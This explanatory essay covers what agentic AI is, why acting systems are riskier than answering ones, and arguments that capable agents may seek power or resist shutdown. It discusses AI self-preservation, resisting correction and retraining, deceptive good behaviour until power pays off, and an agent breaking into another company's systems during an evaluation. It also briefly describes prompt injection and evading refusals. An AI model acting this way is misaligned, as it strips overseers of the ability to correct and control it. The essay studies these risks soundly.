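# Why agentic AI would be a serious safety concern, and when observers should update on whether it has arrived

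## What is agentic AI, and in what senses could it arrive?

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings, with little human direction. Computer scientists have spoken of "agents" since the 1970s, and Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook applied the word to anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including thermostats as well as robots. Most of the current argument concerns agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. In the 2020s, LLMs turned out to be general enough problem-solvers to serve as the core of an agent.

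Researchers often cite highly capable, agentic systems as a risk factor for losing control of AI, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Informed people disagree about whether such systems exist, partly because they disagree about what "agentic" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no widely accepted definition of an agent. Two leading developers describe agents differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

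### One task, step by step

An LLM agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. The model alone only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. His example task is adding an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

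The person types that request, and the surrounding program puts it at the end of a much longer text, called the prompt. The prompt starts with general instructions, a list of tools (run a command on this computer, update a plan, search the web), a note of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the person or a request to use a tool.

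In Bolin's example, the model first responds with a tool request, a command that prints the contents of the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, adds the command and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model's next choice, such as opening another file or writing the diagram, can then depend on what the README contains. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a message instead of a tool request, in this case a short note that it has added a diagram. If the person replies that the diagram is missing something, a new round starts with everything from the previous one still in the prompt.

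Nobody told the system which files to read or in what order, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model's working memory of the job is the growing prompt. When the prompt gets too long for the model to handle, the program swaps in a shorter stand-in and carries on. (Verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation in all of this. Staufer and colleagues use them with the same warning, and they imply nothing about intention or consciousness.)

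If the same request goes to a chatbot without tools, the README is not in the conversation unless the person pastes it in. The model replies with a diagram, and the person then has to save it into the file, check that it displays properly and describe any problems to the model. Both products could use the same model, but the Codex program automatically does the executing and reporting that a person has to do with the chatbot.

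Commercial products blur the contrast. ChatGPT, for instance, can answer questions and act unsupervised on websites from the same interface, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate when a request will have consequences outside the chat.

### Agency as a matter of degree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics that each tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. It does not draw a line between agents and other systems, because philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists use "agency" differently, and a yes-or-no definition would have invited a dispute over the word.

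Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions change the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead. Codex, when editing the README, is high on the first two, because the person specified a result but no steps, and Codex changed the file itself. It needs little long-term planning for such a small job.

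Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. Many arrangements fall between these two, and choosing one as the point where agency begins would be arbitrary. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time unattended. They count many factory robots as autonomous but not as agents, because the robots run unattended for long periods but affect only the product in front of them.

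OpenAI's definition, also from 2023, comes from Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They define agenticness as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and split it into four components:

- goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve;
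- environmental complexity: how varied and demanding the settings are in which it succeeds, so that a program expert at every board game outranks one that plays only chess;
- adaptability: how well it copes with the unexpected;
- independent execution: how reliably it succeeds with little human intervention.

Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They expected progress along each dimension separately. That is a good reason to describe systems as more or less agentic, because observers could infer little about the other dimensions from a system passing a threshold on one.

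The two accounts overlap but can rank the same system differently. Every part of OpenAI's account depends on how well the system succeeds, so a clumsy agent with unrestricted access to a company's live database would score low on most of its components. The same agent would score very high on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. Anyone worried about accidents would want to know how it scores on both accounts.

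There is no single scale of agency either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, in that order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it has tools. The car acts with less supervision in an environment where mistakes are harder to undo, while the language model can do many more kinds of work. Which is more agentic depends on how one weights the four properties, and there is no agreed weighting.

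### How much the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a narrower classification based only on supervision. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, they keep the model, tools and computer fixed and run the same request at every level, asking the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

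| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises on demand and completes code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the user about direction and sources; the user can comment or pause it, not take over |
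| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for things like a password or a sign-off on the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its log or switch it off |

Since capability stays fixed in this exercise, developers decide the level. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to products on the market at the end of 2025. They put ChatGPT Agent, which works in a hosted virtual computer and asks for approval before steps such as paying at a checkout, at levels 2 to 4. They put Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, at levels 4 to 5 because it carried out requests without stopping for approval.

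Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, shows how fast a product can move on this scale. Its original default was to ask the user before every file change and every command. By Feng and colleagues' standard that is low autonomy, however capable the model. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which the model makes those permission decisions itself, while separate safeguards check actions before they run. Auto mode has since become the default on several plans, which puts the ordinary Claude Code session at about level 4. (Level 5 would leave the user no way to step in except the off-switch.)

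Users had already been heading that way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Feng and colleagues had listed as a hazard of level 4 that a disengaged user may approve things without reading them. The 3% figure is consistent with that, but equally consistent with nearly all the requests having been harmless. Other usage data suggest that people had not stopped watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

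### Three senses of arrival

Someone who says agentic AI has arrived may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

In the weakest sense, agentic AI has arrived if people are using AI systems that act through tools, such as by browsing, running code, sending messages or spending money. Observers can check this by looking at the products on sale. Staufer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring among other things that a product make at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer and adapt to new tasks. They indexed 30 products that met this standard by the end of 2025, so agentic AI has already arrived in the weakest sense.

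A stronger claim is autonomous competence, meaning that a system can finish long, difficult tasks without human help. Testing this requires choosing a task length and a success rate. People who agree about every measurement can still disagree about whether agentic AI has arrived because they have different thresholds in mind. Researchers often report a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

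Feng and colleagues propose another test. An evaluator runs the agent with no user, then adds help one level at a time until the agent passes a success threshold, and records how much help it needed. The procedure is sensible, but it is in slight tension with their view of autonomy as a design decision. The score does not distinguish an agent that needs help because it cannot do the task alone from one that needs help because its developers built it to wait for a person.

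Some definitions also require a system to have persistent goals of its own, meaning that it keeps pursuing an aim across situations, including an aim its operator did not set. Among the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect is one by Franklin and Graesser from 1997, in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves reserve their top grade of goal complexity for systems that can generate their own goal structures. OpenAI's definition deliberately omits this requirement. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from self-motivation and generally assume that humans define the goals. Chan and colleagues' wording "as if" also avoids the requirement, since a system can act as if it had an objective while merely carrying out an assignment.

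The Codex loop helps explain why many definitions leave this out. The user's message supplies the goal, and after the model returns its final message, the loop stops until the user writes again. If such a system had aims of its own, they would have to be in the model, as tendencies left by training that show up under many different prompts. Reading the program around the model cannot establish whether the model has such tendencies, and attempts to detect them from behaviour rely on formal measures of goal-directedness that are still debated.

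Two people can therefore disagree about whether agentic AI has arrived and both be right, because they mean different things by the term. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy opens with the words "AI agents are here". It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and it samples nearly a million tool calls by such systems, so a reader who accepts that definition has enough evidence to agree. Another reader might say that agentic AI is not here, because she takes the phrase to mean a system that she could expect to finish a difficult week-long project.

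The study's finding that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way is weak support for her view, because it describes how people use the systems and not what the systems could do alone. Anthropic itself concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The study also cites a capability test that supports her better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That is well short of a week's work that she can rely on, so by her standard she was right that February. If she had asked only for an afternoon's work done half the time, the same estimate would have meant that agentic AI had arrived. Neither reader has yet said whether Claude has goals of its own.

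## Why is a system that acts more dangerous than one that answers?

Many of the dangers of agentic AI come from delegating the actions in a task as well as the thinking. These dangers would exist even if no system ever had goals of its own, and ordinary software has already caused some of them.

### Acting before anyone checks

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if someone believes it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed. A passenger had to trust the claim and buy a ticket to lose money, and could have checked the airline's rules first. The report also lists an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside company's tool, and nobody could take the image back once it was sent.

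Chan and colleagues call this property directness of impact, and speed makes it more dangerous. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour because of faulty trading software. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, finds this unsurprising because high-speed trading firms cannot have many people in the process. When something goes wrong, people struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

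A person who reads a system's answer before acting on it has at least a chance to catch a mistake. Gwern points out, though, that the more people trust a system's answers, the less they check them.

Agents also build each step on the results of earlier steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, steps fail independently, and nothing corrects mistakes. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time.

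Real agents do better than this formula when they notice a failed command and try again. The errors that matter most are the ones that look like successes. If an agent booking a trip gets the date wrong, it may go on to pay for a flight, a hotel and a car that match one another but are all for the wrong week. A chatbot could make the same mistake, but the traveller would see the date before paying. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of late 2025, agents could not reliably plan and book travel, failed more often on longer tasks, and had trouble recovering from basic errors. Better models will make fewer such errors, but people will also give them longer jobs and access to more valuable things that they could damage.

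### Misuse without accomplices

Someone who wants to break into a company's network needs the skills to do it or accomplices who have them. Accomplices want to be paid, and they may refuse or go to the police. A chatbot can supply some of the knowledge, but the criminal still has to do the work, whereas a capable agent could do the work too.

AI had already become useful to attackers by the end of 2025. The international report found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. When the report came out, TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* summarised its evidence that AI systems could help at many steps, such as finding targets and writing malicious code, but could not reliably carry out a long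 attack without human help. Because of events in 2026, that limit no longer holds.

Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, so an agent can refuse to help, as a human accomplice can. But users can sometimes get around this by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models, whose files the developer has published for anyone to run.

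Criminals can also misuse an agent that belongs to someone else. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads while working. The agent may follow those instructions against its user's wishes. A chatbot that follows such instructions gives a bad answer, but an agent with access to the user's email could send messages to the attacker.

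### Many agents at once

Human employees tend to make different mistakes from one another. If each of 1,000 clerks has an independent 1% chance of misreading a form, about ten will misread it. If 1,000 agents run on the same model and receive the same form, nearly all may misread it, or none. The average number of errors could be the same, but only the agents are likely to fail all at once. A second agent built on the same model is also a poor check on the first.

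Chan and colleagues point to some evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The algorithm may have been working exactly as intended. Each rent it set had little effect by itself, so the harm, if the evidence is right, came from all of them together.

Agents that work properly alone can still cause trouble when they interact. The standard precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one another's trades and contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the US stock market. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva put the cost at about $1 trillion, although prices largely recovered the same day.

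They imagine worse versions with AI agents. Agents running different pieces of laboratory equipment could miscoordinate over biosafety rules and release a pathogen. If one state uses an agent to attack networks and another uses one to defend them, each agent may learn that aggression works best, and the two could escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems, partly because few people have been able to look for them. According to SIPRI, most safety evaluations happen inside individual AI companies, and no framework requires or enables those companies to test their agents against one another's.

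### Who is responsible

If an agent sends a private image to the wrong place, the user could blame the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, the owner of the outside tool, or herself for giving the agent access. If none of them expects to pay for the harm, none has much reason to spend money preventing it, so unclear responsibility makes the other dangers more likely.

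Chan and colleagues discuss this as a "responsibility gap" between engineers and the distant consequences of what they build. They insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility onto it, and compare the case to that of an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Applying this principle still requires someone to reconstruct what happened. The international report warns that investigators may be unable to tell when and how a failure occurred if several agents took part.

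Governments have started to respond. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Singapore's January 2026 framework, which covers erroneous and unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems, and asks organisations to "make humans meaningfully accountable". It is hard to decide which humans should be accountable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

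In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also chairs the international report, says that an AI's small mistake might kill somebody, but that wiping out humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period. On that view, accidents of the kinds above are unlikely to kill everyone. Misuse is a partial exception, because a person can supply the intention and agents can do the coordinating.

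### Building only systems that answer

An obvious response is to build only systems that give answers, and leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this proposal, which Gwern quotes at length. Karnofsky describes a "tool" as a program that calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the calculation to the user, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one. An "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps, so they can leave out the second.

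Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extends the idea to AI that can do nearly everything. In his model, comprehensive AI services, general ability comes from a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services, so no single system has to be a general-purpose agent. Drexler argues, in Gwern's summary, that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. He does not dismiss worries about agents, and in a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he describes their importance as "assumed, not debated".

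### Scientist AI

Both proposals assume that an answering system will answer honestly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that current training methods ensure this. LLMs first learn to imitate human text, and then learn from people's approval of their answers. Human text is sometimes deceptive, and people sometimes approve of pleasant falsehoods, so a model could learn to produce both.

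Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio compares today's training to training an actor, and says he wants to train a psychologist instead. His example is a job applicant who tells an interviewer, "I agree with you." An LLM learns to produce such sentences in similar situations. The developers of a Scientist AI would record only that the applicant said it, which is true whether or not she meant it. The system would then estimate how likely it is that she said it because she agrees, because she wants the job, or for some other reason.

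*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the idea mathematically. The central component, the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true in that context. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideally consistent reasoner would reach from fixed starting assumptions and the available data.

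Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. For example, if training rewarded election forecasts that came true after publication, a system could score well by publishing forecasts that swayed voters.

The Predictor could help scientists directly or check an agent's actions before they happen. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the patch. The surrounding program converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the patch if installing it raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. This limits the factor by which an action may multiply the odds of harm.

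Suppose the chance of an outage is 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 1 in 100 with it. The patch multiplies the odds of an outage by about 101, so a program that limits increases in the odds of harm to tenfold would block it. The same limit would allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 75%, because that only triples the odds. Choosing the threshold is therefore a serious decision, and a relative limit may need to be combined with an absolute one.

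The argument that the Predictor is safe relies on dangerous Predictors being rare. To get a harmful plan past the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and training does not directly reward moving towards them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. How reassuring the proof is depends on whether a real training process would satisfy those assumptions.

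As of the paper's July 2026 version, the design was incomplete. Its first stage, which has to separate facts about the world from things that people merely said, had a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the Predictor's estimates of harm can only be as good as its data allow. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests one way to handle uncertain cases. A Predictor could give a range for the probability of harm instead of one number, and the program could then allow an action, block it, or defer the decision.

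If it worked, a guardrail of this kind would restore a check between an agent's decision and its effect. It would do less to prevent correlated failure, because thousands of agents relying on the same Predictor would share its blind spots.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern argues that even safe and useful tools will lose out to agents, for two reasons. The economic reason is that people slow things down. If human checks take up a share h of the time a process needs, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed. People may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, human players once added a good deal by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as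 trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

Military competition adds to the pressure. Chan and colleagues warn that if one military introduces a more agentic system, its rivals may feel forced to follow.

The technical reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose its next experiment or training example learns more from the same effort than one that can't. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

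There are good replies to the technical argument. Many of the "actions" in Gwern's examples happen inside the computation, such as concentrating on part of an image or picking which data to study. A system can do these without permission to send an email. The claim that an agent can always imitate a tool concerns performance and leaves out the harm from accidents. Most of a system's intelligence may also come from learning to predict fixed data, with agency adding relatively little. That described the first chatbots well, but the international report found that recent improvements have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation while the model is in use. Bengio and colleagues maintain that a Scientist AI could design good experiments from its probabilities alone, without agents trained by reward. Nobody can settle that until there is a capable Scientist AI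 to compare with the agents.

Gwern's economic argument has held up better. Companies built agents, and users wanted them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that deployment increased sharply during 2025 and that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. A Scientist AI guardrail would ease some of the pressure because a program would do the checking, so nobody would have to wait for a person.

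Turning an answering system into an agent can also be very easy, because anyone with access to a suitable model can write a program like Codex's to carry out the model's requests. A policy of building only systems that answer would therefore have to cover what other people connect to them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, since it may be the most capable resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that training AI systems to be effective tends in itself to make them behave more like agents.

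### Ordinary safeguards and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society can manage these dangers in much the same way as those of other powerful technologies. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. Before a new capability affects society, companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the cost of not modernising it is enormous.

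Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and they say that a reader can accept either argument without the other. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An agent without the password to a bank account cannot empty the account, however clever it is. They conclude that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

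Ordinary safeguards address several of the dangers above. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, test it in an isolated environment, and install circuit breakers that stop it and call a person when something looks wrong. A spending cap would have limited the damage from the badly booked trip. But Bengio and colleagues found that no combination of current methods gives the reliability that critical uses require. Some safeguards also make the agent wait for a person, which brings back the disadvantage that Gwern describes.

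Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse. A hospital may take years to approve an agent, but a criminal can use one without waiting for an institution to change. METR also reported that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, which makes it harder to argue that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that giving agents tools and a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the break-in. If so, safeguards have to be in place before a product goes on sale, and slow adoption afterward gives nobody extra time to build them.

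## Why might a capable agent seek power or resist correction?

A spending cap works well against an agent that makes mistakes, but less well against one that looks for ways around it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts this second kind of agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong goal might try to spread, and might plan better than the people trying to contain it.

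The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Training can produce an agent with a goal that nobody intended.
2. For most goals, an agent achieves more if it has resources and stays switched on.
3. A capable planner that understands its situation will recognise this and act on it.
4. People may then fail to correct the agent, because it works against their attempts.

To seek power or resist correction, an agent needs a goal that lasts long enough to plan around, but it doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Accidents and misuse can happen without such a goal. Whether agents that become competent at long tasks also develop such goals is a separate question.

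### Useful for almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he illustrated the case for self-protection with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess while it is off.

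Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim therefore allows for a chess robot that accepts being turned off, if its designers deliberately build it that way. Much of the later disagreement is about how difficult that would be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a highly skilled agent could use these abilities to count the grains of sand on an island. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not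 change its goal to winning. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is or how hard it would be to give a system the goal its developers want.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

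Survival is on the list because an agent has to exist to keep working on its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Carlsmith cites, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But a software agent that can copy itself may lose little when one copy is shut down, provided that another copy with the same goal carries on, so keeping the goal can matter more to it than keeping any particular copy running. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can expect fewer digits if its developers retrain it to write poetry, which gives it a reason to prevent the retraining.

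An agent with a modest goal may still seek power. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. If it can never be quite certain that it counted them correctly, and checking again sacrifices nothing it cares about, it has a reason to keep checking and to acquire whatever would make the checks more reliable.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep its side of a deal. It might not seek information if it has reliable expert advice, and it might leave resources alone if collecting them takes too much effort or strong competitors already hold them. He finds Omohundro's word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas an agent can pursue a goal because it has good reasons to, as most people do when they fill in tax returns.

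An agent could be helpful only as a means to another goal, as someone might pay taxes only to avoid a penalty. The pi-calculating agent might promote human welfare as long as this was the best way to get more digits, and stop as soon as it found a better one. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence about what it would do with more power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and set out his argument so that readers could dispute each premise separately. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion; make plans and carry them out; and model fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). *A Review of the Evidence for Existential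 Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises as narrower claims, adds a precondition called situational awareness, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. A system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it predicts prices badly is incompetent but not misaligned. Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm. The system would be seeking power if it also hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted people who tried to take back control of the grid.

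The six premises are about what happens by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
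| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, and when he used low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A long chain of premises can also make the estimate too low, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability and because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

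The breakdown helps an observer work out how much the arrival of agentic AI should change her estimate. If she decides that companies are already building APS systems, she can set the first two probabilities to 100%. Keeping Carlsmith's other numbers then raises her estimate from about 5% to about 10%. But those numbers might change too. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what systems aim at, and an early arrival would remove most of that time.

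Testing might weaken the third premise, because companies don't want to sell a product that steals from them and so have a reason to catch such behavior before release. Carlsmith thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, since a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. But developers might overestimate their ability to control a profitable system, or deploy it because a rival is about to release one. A system with long-term goals might also behave well until seeking power is worth the risk of getting caught.

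He does not think disaster is inevitable even after serious failures. Early incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in nuclear power. Such corrections have less time to work if AI improves very quickly. They may also fail if safer methods are so expensive that careful developers fall behind careless ones.

Carlsmith cites a game of hide and seek as evidence that learning systems discover the value of resources. OpenAI set up the game between two teams of simulated agents. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and neither team earned any for touching the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders nevertheless learned to wall themselves in with blocks. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the walls, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. The agents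 were clearly acquiring resources as a means to something else, but controlling blocks and ramps was an excellent way to win that game, and nobody was trying to train them not to do it.

### A theorem about staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the convergence claim. To see the main idea, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose between outcomes A, B and C. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest number.

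If the four numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to get the highest number. Shutdown is therefore best in a quarter of the draws, and staying on is best in three quarters. If staying on gave access to n outcomes, it would be best in n/(n + 1) of the draws, or 99% of them if n is 99. The agent usually avoids S without any special dislike of shutdown, just as it usually avoids A, because the best outcome is more likely to be one of the other three.

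The theorem is about rearrangements of rewards, so it does not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements in this way when they say that "most" reward functions favour an action. They prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

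They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, because the agent can only collect the reward of S, which averages 1/2. If the agent is on and can settle in the best of A, B and C, its power is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

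Seeking power is not always optimal under this definition. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where the action that leads to more power is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

The result about shutdown assumes that:

- the agent acts optimally, which real systems rarely do in complicated environments;
- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of the current one;
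- the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future;
- shutdown is permanent, and the agent is physically able to avoid it.

How often shutdown is the best option depends heavily on the agent's patience. An agent that cared only about the very next state would place no value on the choice between A, B and C until it got there. With independent draws, shutdown would then be best half the time.

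Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also do not show when an agent that seeks power would take it from others. They conjecture that such an agent would do so by accumulating resources, but their formal environments contain only one agent.

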